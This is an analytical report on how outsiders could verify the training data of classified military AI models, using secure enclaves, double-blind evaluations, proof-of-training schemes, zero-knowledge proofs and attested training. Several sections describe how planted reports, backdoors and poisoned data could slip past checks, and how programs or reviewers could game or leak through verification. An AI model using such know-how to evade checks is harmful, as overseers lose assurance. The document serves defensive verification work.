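Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the code and return the results, so people accounted for about 96 percent of the time. The total seems to exclude setting up the servers.

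The pilot showed that two organizations could follow the procedure, but not that they would trust it with anything valuable. OpenMined has since acknowledged that the pilot missed the main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides. Participants also found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. A simpler display would help a military program too, but an official who relied on it to give approval, without understanding the code behind it, would not meet the two-person standard.

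### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

The first trial with real secrets took place in 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside organizations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it keeps secret. One was AVERI, a nonprofit auditor led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other organization, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, ran a separate evaluation with its own secret prompts.

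The AVERI test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to run AI models. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

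AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection:

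- Google would have needed too much engineering work to rebuild the model from open-source components. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in the enclave without AVERI inspecting it or checking it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce a build exactly, because each one uses a private signing key.
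- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

All three gaps left AVERI relying on Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." This is probably true in practice, since Google had little to gain from looking and a lot to lose if someone found out, but the technical guarantee is weaker than the statement implies. Reviewers would need to place at least as much trust in a military program that owned the data, ran the machines and verified its own attestation.

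Trask and colleagues put the processing slowdown from secure enclaves at less than 5 percent, although that figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, not from the pilot. They found that the main burden was still the human work of legal agreements and code review. That burden would probably be heavier in a compartment, where even the lawyers need to be on the access list.

### The Dailymotion pilot

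Both enclave trials hid test questions and model weights. No reviewer in either trial inspected hidden training data, which is what a military reviewer most needs to do. The closest precedent is the Dailymotion audit, which does not seem to have used an enclave.

One trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms were steering people toward extremist material, but the companies were reluctant to share their data. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how OpenMined installed its software at Dailymotion and LinkedIn in response. Four outside researchers could then send questions to both companies.

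*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dailymotion provided 10 million records of videos that its three algorithms had recommended. Each video had an internal "suggestiveness score" that combined signs of violence and sexual content. Dailymotion's staff reviewed every query by hand.

The researchers needed the company's data, as any outsider would have, to learn how its algorithms recommended videos. They found that the main algorithm, which handled 77 percent of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. The most popular tenth of videos received 75 percent of the main algorithm's recommendations.

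However, the researchers had to accept the company's suggestiveness scores without checking them. They never saw the individual records, so they presumably could not watch a sample of low-scoring videos to check whether those videos were harmless. If a military reviewer's software counted the reports labeled "routine," the reviewer would likewise not learn whether the labels were right.

For its part of the pilot, LinkedIn provided about 70 million records and protected its answers to queries with differential privacy. The researchers needed mock data to write working code, but the mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, with few outliers. Code that worked on it ran into unexpected trouble on the real records, and the researchers had to send further queries to find out why. This could be a serious problem for a reviewer looking for planted reports, which might be among the outliers.

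### How a review of training data could work

A program could combine the Dailymotion procedure with an enclave. For the model that warns of unusual naval movements, the review might go like this:

1. The program computes a fingerprint of the whole training dataset and gives it to the reviewer. If anyone changes a record after seeing the checks, the fingerprint will no longer match.
2. The program gives the reviewer a few hundred invented reports in the same format as the real ones. The reviewer uses them to write and debug the checks.
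3. Program staff read the code and approve it, along with the exact form of the results, such as six numbers and no text.
4. Both sides compare the enclave's attestation with the fingerprints of the approved software. If they match, the program sends in the real records.
5. The checks run on every record. The enclave sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

There seems to be no public trial of this full procedure on training data, classified or otherwise.

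The program, not the enclave, would hide the records from the reviewer, by controlling the code and the results as Dailymotion did. The enclave mainly gives the reviewer proof that the approved checks ran on the agreed file and that nobody altered the answers. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who received only yes-or-no answers could not tell when the developer had substituted false ones. Attestation would largely solve that problem, but it would not show that the model had been trained on the same file, which requires a different kind of proof.

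A program could send different results to different people. Suppose an adversary has planted 250 false reports in a dataset of 100,000, and a check flags 80 percent of false reports and 1 percent of genuine ones. It would flag about 200 false reports and 998 genuine ones. Someone with access to the compartment could receive the record numbers and read those 1,198 reports. About one in six would be false, compared with one in 400 in the whole dataset.

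The outside reviewer might receive only the total number of flagged reports, in this case 1,198. If the check flags 1 percent of genuine reports, a clean dataset would normally produce a total within about 60 of 1,000, so 1,198 would suggest a problem. But the reviewer estimated the 1 percent rate on invented reports. If real reports are messier and the check flags 1.2 percent of them, a clean dataset would produce about 1,200 flags. The reviewer could not tell these cases apart without help from someone who can read the flagged reports.

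An enclave is therefore most useful when paired with a cleared reader. The outsider writes the checks and can prove that they ran, and the cleared reader examines the results. The reader needs little knowledge of machine learning, so the job is easier to fill from an existing access list. But the reader needs to be independent of the program's managers, who could otherwise explain away all 1,198 reports.

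### The owner's veto

Data owners in OpenMined's trials could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner suggest that a law could require owners to cooperate with important research. Their example is a proposed US bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the data.

A military version could give the decision to an office outside the program. That office could approve a standard set of checks for every training dataset, such as checks for duplicate reports, test reports that had slipped into the training data, and labels that disagree with those on similar reports. A program would have to persuade the office to drop a standard check, but an outside reviewer would have to persuade the program to allow an unusual one. Standard checks would also save time, because staff would need to review their code only once. However,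 a dishonest insider could learn the standard checks and plant reports that pass them, so the reviewer would still need some new checks.

The approved-list method makes it possible to hide those new checks from the program, but security officers would be right to hesitate. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which had no reason to fear what the prompts would do. Hidden code that reads an informant's reports is a bigger risk, even without network access, because its results could reveal what it read. A simpler defense is to fix the dataset's fingerprint before the program sees the checks. The program can then read the checks in full, because it is too late to clean up the records.

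The approval step also requires someone who understands both the code and the compartment's secrets well enough to judge whether a result would reveal anything secret. In the earlier estimate, only 12 of 400 people on the access list knew enough about machine learning to review the model, and nine of them worked inside the program. With an enclave, the program does not have to read in the outside reviewer, but some of those 12 people must take on the work of approving results.

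### Leaks through the results

A reviewer can reconstruct a secret from enough small answers. Seventeen yes-or-no answers can single out any one of 100,000 records, because 2^17 is about 131,000. Identifying each letter of a name takes at most five more. A dishonest reviewer could therefore find one report and spell out an eight-letter cover name from it with 57 answers.

Program staff would notice a check that returned the third letter of a name, but they might miss one that encoded the letter in the last digits of an error rate. Rounding the results and limiting how many the reviewer receives both help. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) takes a strict approach in which the audit code produces a single combined result. The program could also add noise, but noise that hides a source can also hide planted reports.

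The leak is harder to rule out if the reviewer wants to run an AI model inside the enclave. A model could read each report and judge whether it looked planted, which simple code cannot do well. But nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will write. Program staff would probably have to limit its output to a fixed form, such as a suspicion score from 0 to 10 for each report, and release only the number of reports with each score. The model's written reasons could go to the cleared reader.

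### Control of the building

The operator of an enclave cannot see inside it but can switch it off, which Trask and colleagues describe as the host's only special privilege. In a classified facility, the operator also controls the network and decides what leaves the building. Program staff who expected a bad result could stop the run, blame a technical fault and try again with a different dataset. The reviewer should therefore investigate any missing result and record every dataset fingerprint the program submits.

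Physical control matters because researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclave hardware, including some that an attacker with access to the machine could exploit. A commercial cloud company risks losing customers if it is caught tampering. That deterrent doesn't apply to a secret program, which has no customers and whose machines few outsiders could inspect.

One precaution is to put the enclave in another agency's accredited facility. Another is to repeat the checks on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more trustworthy, since a forger would have to defeat every chip, but it also puts the data at greater risk, because a flaw in any one chip could expose it. That risk should matter much less to a military program than to a company, because the program's own staff already hold the records and all the machines would be inside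 buildings approved for those records.

The program would also need its own way to verify attestations. The 2024 pilot used verification services run by Microsoft and Nvidia, and the 2026 trial used Google's, but a classified network with no internet connection could not reach them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone can run such a service, but its users have to trust whoever does. If the program ran it, the reviewer would be relying on the program to certify itself. It would be better for the reviewer to check the signed report independently outside the facility, which should be possible if security officers agree that a list of software fingerprints is not secret.

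### Making sense of the results

Two compatible accounts of the Dailymotion audit leave different impressions, so correct results can still mislead someone who reads only one account. Beers and Toner summarize the audit as finding that the company's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues emphasize the sharp difference between the main algorithm and the other two, and suggest the company may have separated the content on purpose to protect advertisers or satisfy regulators. The data alone could not show the company's intent.

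A military reviewer would face harder questions of this kind. If a check found that the number of reports labeled "unusual" had tripled in one month, the cause might be reports planted by an adversary, an exercise by the rival navy, or stricter analysts hired by the program. A naval intelligence specialist could quickly suggest which explanation to test, but a machine-learning engineer working from six numbers probably could not.

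Checks also find only what someone thought to look for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a tool that checks whether a dataset contains a particular item could help to find copyright violations but is likely insufficient for an open-ended search for harmful content. People notice unexpected faults by reading raw examples. Someone writing checks in advance would be unlikely to anticipate a mistake like the one SKYNET made when it gave its highest score to a journalist.

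The reviewer can partly make up for this by working in rounds, using each set of results to choose the next checks. The researchers at LinkedIn had to work this way. But each round would need a new approval and would reveal a little more about the data.

### Large models and clusters

The 2026 trial used one H100 and one of Google's smaller models. Larger models need many chips working together, and the H100 is poorly suited to that. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other H100s, so data passing between chips must take a slower, protected route through the host processor. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

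*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured four Blackwell chips on one machine and found that encrypting the links between them cut the speed of direct transfers by about 11 to 18 percent. Small messages took about four times as long to arrive, which matters most for models that constantly pass small pieces of work from chip to chip. Nvidia has announced confidential computing for a whole rack of its newer Rubin chips and expected its partners to start offering the chips in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

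Clusters of many machines are still a research problem. Trask and colleagues call them the next milestone for double-blind evaluation. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal secrets about the model, even if nobody can read the messages.

These limits matter much less for checking training data than for running or training a large model. A dataset of 100,000 reports would fit easily on one machine. If each report is 500 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a model would have to process 50 million tokens. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small language model at 1.84 tokens per second in an enclave without an AI chip. At that speed, the job would take more than ten months. The same model ran at 202 tokens per second on an ordinary AI chip without an enclave, which would cut the time to about three days.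 If Nvidia's figure for the slowdown is roughly right, an enclave with an H100 would add only a few hours.

### Government use

Governments have begun experimenting with secure enclaves, but no public source shows a government using one to review classified training data. The British and Singaporean institutes took part in the two trials. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among several reasons data, models or tests might have to stay confidential. The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement does not mention classified systems or the Pentagon.

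A military program could run a small trial without waiting for those standards. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has proposed that outsiders inspect the training runs of leading AI models and, according to MINT Research, suggested that pilots could start with an outdated run. The Pentagon could likewise plant false reports in an old, unclassified dataset, then compare how many one reviewer finds by reading the records directly with how many another finds by working only through an enclave. The difference would give the first real measure of how much a reviewer misses by not seeing the data.

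## Prototype proofs of which data trained a model

An enclave can prove that a reviewer's checks ran on a particular file, but not that the program trained its model on that file. This matters most when a dataset draws on several compartments. Each compartment could have its own reviewer to read and approve its share of the records, but an outsider would still need evidence that the program trained the model on the approved records and nothing else. Researchers have built prototypes that could supply this evidence, though apparently nobody has used one on classified data.

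### Two compartments and one training run

A cryptographic commitment is a fingerprint that fixes a dataset without revealing it. Software adds a secret random number to each record and hashes the result. Intelligence reports can be easy to guess, so without the random number, someone who suspected that a report read "three frigates left port on June 4" could hash that sentence and look for a match.

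The software then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The tree lets the program prove later that a particular report was in a dataset of 60,000 by revealing only 16 other fingerprints, because 2^16 is about 65,500. If an agency stopped believing an informant, it could use this to find out whether a model was trained on the informant's reports.

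Suppose a model that warns of unusual naval movements will learn from 60,000 intercepted radio messages in one compartment and 40,000 satellite reports in another. An inspector with access to neither compartment could check the training like this:

1. The radio reviewer approves the 60,000 messages and signs their fingerprint.
2. The satellite reviewer does the same for the 40,000 satellite reports.
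3. The program gives the inspector the fingerprint of the starting model and the training settings, such as one pass through the data in batches of 100, or 1,000 steps.
4. The program trains the model. It gives the inspector the finished model's fingerprint and a proof that these settings and the two signed datasets turn the starting model into the finished one.
5. The inspector checks both signatures and the proof, and confirms that analysts are using the model with that fingerprint.

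If someone adds 250 reports to the satellite data after the reviewer signs it, the data's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the signature. But if the program secretly trains on 250 reports from a third source, both signatures remain valid, and only the proof in step 4 can expose the addition.

Step 4 is also the hardest to carry out. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls it feasible with current methods to prove which model is running, but lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

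A log is the substitute for a proof that requires the least computation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one that records which documents the trainer used at each step and a fingerprint of the model afterward. Nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed, but a dishonest program could write false entries from the start because nobody recomputes the steps to check them.

### Proof-of-training-data

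*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's version, the trainer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the scheme relies on checks that take less.

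The trainer must use the dataset's fingerprint to generate the random order of the records. This prevents the trainer from working backward from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset. Changing one character in one record would reshuffle all of them, and the checkpoints would not match the new order.

Another check relies on a model fitting records especially well just after training on them. At each checkpoint, the verifier takes 1 percent of the records the trainer claims to have just used and compares how well the model performs on them and on records kept out of training. If the trainer invented the checkpoint or skipped many of the records, the model's usual advantage on the claimed records is missing or weaker. These two checks together use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. The verifier can also retrain a suspicious segment between two checkpoints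 and see whether the result matches the later one.

Choi and colleagues tested the scheme on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, dividing its training into 18 segments. The memorization check exposed invented checkpoints and skipped records. It could not detect undeclared records, because the verifier did not know which records to look for. When the researchers secretly added computer code to one segment, increasing its data by 5 percent, the model's weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the addition.

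A smaller addition might not leave such a sign. If it affected only one of the 18 segments, a verifier who retrained two at random would have an 11 percent chance of including that segment. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme cannot yet detect planted backdoors, and the poisoning experiments showed that a backdoor may need only a few hundred records. The scheme also does not work for reinforcement learning, which a program might use in the last stage of training, when analysts rank the model's answers.

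The main drawback for a compartmented program is that the verifier sees everything. Retraining a segment requires the actual records, so the verifier would have to be on both access lists. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and giving the verifier only fingerprints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces this idea to Shavit, who proposed it because zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient.

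A newer scheme, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), makes undeclared data harder to hide. The trainer's computer produces a signed record of every update to the model, and randomly selected updates are rerun to check them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. However, the fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behavior. A military project with skilled engineers and full control of the machine might be able to do so.

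### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave the stated result without revealing its inputs. The program commits to all the numbers in a training step, including the records, the weights and the intermediate results, and expresses the step as equations between them. It then turns the equations into polynomials, which the inspector tests at random points without seeing the committed numbers.

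Random tests work because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a false claim produces a wrong polynomial of degree 3, and the inspector tests it at one of about 2^254 points chosen at random, the chance of missing the error is at most about 3 in 2^254. Training consists mostly of adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about the sum of a million products to 20 short rounds of tests, because 2^20 is about a million.

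The method hides the data and the model but not the training procedure, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Revealing the procedure should be acceptable to most military programs, since training settings reveal little about intelligence sources.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. These seem to be the largest models in any published proof of fine-tuning. For the slowest, OPT-13B, the proof took 249 seconds, the commitments another 554, and checking less than four. This is a large advance on Kaizen, a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million parameters. But each zkLoRA proof covered one step on one training example, not a whole training run.

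*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured the same system again with inputs of different lengths. Wang worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent check. The times below exclude one-time setup, and the last column compares proving a step with running it.

| Model size | Input length (tokens) | Proving one step | Checking the proof | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
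| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 13 s | not measured |
| 13 billion | 512 | 95 s | 20 s | not measured |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s | not measured |

These proofs take a lot of computation, but perhaps not too much for a small military model. If each of the 100,000 reports is about 500 tokens long and the program trains on them one at a time, proving a single pass with the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 110 days on one chip. Because the program would already have the weights from every step, it could prove many steps at once, and 100 chips might finish in just over a day. Checking the proofs one by one would take another 23 days on one machine.

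Someone would also have to link the 100,000 proofs to show that each step started where the previous one ended. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports folding the proofs for a whole run into one certificate that takes less than a fifth of a second to check. As Xia and colleagues note, the paper does not report the size of the model, so it is weak evidence that the method would work at 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger.

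The proofs also need whole numbers, while ordinary training on AI chips uses rounded decimals. Unless the program trains the model in the same arithmetic as the proof, the proof describes a slightly different model from the one analysts use. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether training in the proof's arithmetic would make models less accurate.

A competent person also needs to check the proof software. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model produced a given answer, accepted altered weights because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim being proved. An inspector using software with a similar fault could approve the wrong model.

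Some systems called proofs of training do not cover the training data. Liang, Guo and colleagues argue in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that proving every training step is impractical for large language models. In their system, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score. This would stop a military program from secretly substituting a better model for the test, but it would not show which reports the model was trained on.

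ZkAudit is closer to what an inspector of military data would want. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the trainer first proves the committed data produced the model. Auditors can then request a calculation on the data and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. The inspector could, for example, ask how many satellite reports came from each year. But Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit needed 328 seconds per training step for an image model with only 3.5 million parameters.

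### Attested training

Hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the trainer uses ordinary AI chips and regularly saves the state of the training, along with its fingerprints. These states divide the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a secure enclave recomputes them and reports whether the results match.

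Recording the states of a 14-billion-parameter model increased training time by 11 to 28 percent, and recomputing a block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Zero-knowledge proofs for a slightly smaller model take thousands of times longer than the training itself. But at the rate Jin and colleagues measured, the saved states for 100,000 reports would take up roughly 9 to 15 terabytes, all of which the program would have to protect as classified.

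Random checks can miss a small amount of tampering. If the program tampers with 100 of a run's 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding a problem. If it tampers with only five, the chance is about 5 percent. Jin and colleagues point out that to detect poisoned data, the customer needs to recompute only the blocks where records enter the model, so an inspector could feasibly check all of those. In their design the customer supplied the training data, whereas here the enclave would have to compare each record with the fingerprints the two reviewers signed. This extension seems modest, but it hasn't been tested.

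A small fine-tuning run might avoid sampling by running entirely inside an enclave. Jin and colleagues consider this impractical, and in their test it made training a small image model about 30 times slower. Newer AI chips with a built-in enclave mode, such as the H100, may be much faster. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 26 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format, which fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

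This approach has lower overhead but requires more trust. As with any enclave, the inspector must trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machines, and Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on the enclave. Trusting the manufacturer may be acceptable to a US inspector, because the military presumably already processes secrets on the same companies' chips. The greater concern is probably that the program physically controls the machines.

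For now, attested training looks more practical for most programs. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense for a small model if the inspector cannot rely on the hardware.

### Approved data can still be bad

A proof of training shows that the program used the declared data, not that the data was sound. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a simpler kind of machine learning, defines the guarantee to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the declared procedure yields the model. The dataset need not be true. If the radio reviewer overlooked 250 planted messages before signing, both signatures would match and the proof would be valid. The proof would also be valid if the web text used to train the starting model contained planted documents.

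A valid proof also does not show whether the trainer discarded other runs. Choi and colleagues let the trainer choose part of the random seed so that honest researchers can repeat experiments. A program could therefore train with different seeds and submit only its luckiest result, unless the inspector requires it to register every run before the run starts.

### Faults that appear only in combination

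Two accurately labeled datasets can make a bad training set when combined. Suppose 2 percent of the radio messages are labeled "unusual," compared with 30 percent of the satellite reports, because the military points satellites at places where it already suspects something. In the combined data, 12,000 of the 13,200 unusual examples, or 91 percent, come from satellites. The model might learn to treat only satellite reports as alarming, and then miss a deployment that only the radio messages reveal.

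The reviewers could also apply different definitions. If radio analysts call a movement unusual when at least three ships leave port together and satellite analysts require six, each set of labels is internally consistent, but the model is trained on contradictory labels for a group of four.

Some false reports can be recognized only by comparing them with other reports. A planted radio message might place a destroyer in port on a day when a satellite photographed it at sea. If one reviewer sees only the radio messages and another sees only the satellite photographs, both would approve their data because neither could see the contradiction. Separate reviewers can also miss overlap between training and test data. If a radio message in the training set describes the same event as a satellite report in the test set, the model's score would be too high, but neither reviewer could find a duplicate.

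The program could look for some of these faults without giving anyone access to both compartments. It could train one model on the radio messages and another on both the radio messages and the satellite reports, then test both models on the same unseen radio messages. If the model trained on both datasets did clearly worse, the datasets would probably conflict. Software in an enclave could also match reports by ship and date and give the inspector only the number of contradictions.

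Even that number could be sensitive, because it would reveal that both compartments watch the same ships. It also would not show which reports were false. Someone with access to both compartments would have to read the reports to find out.
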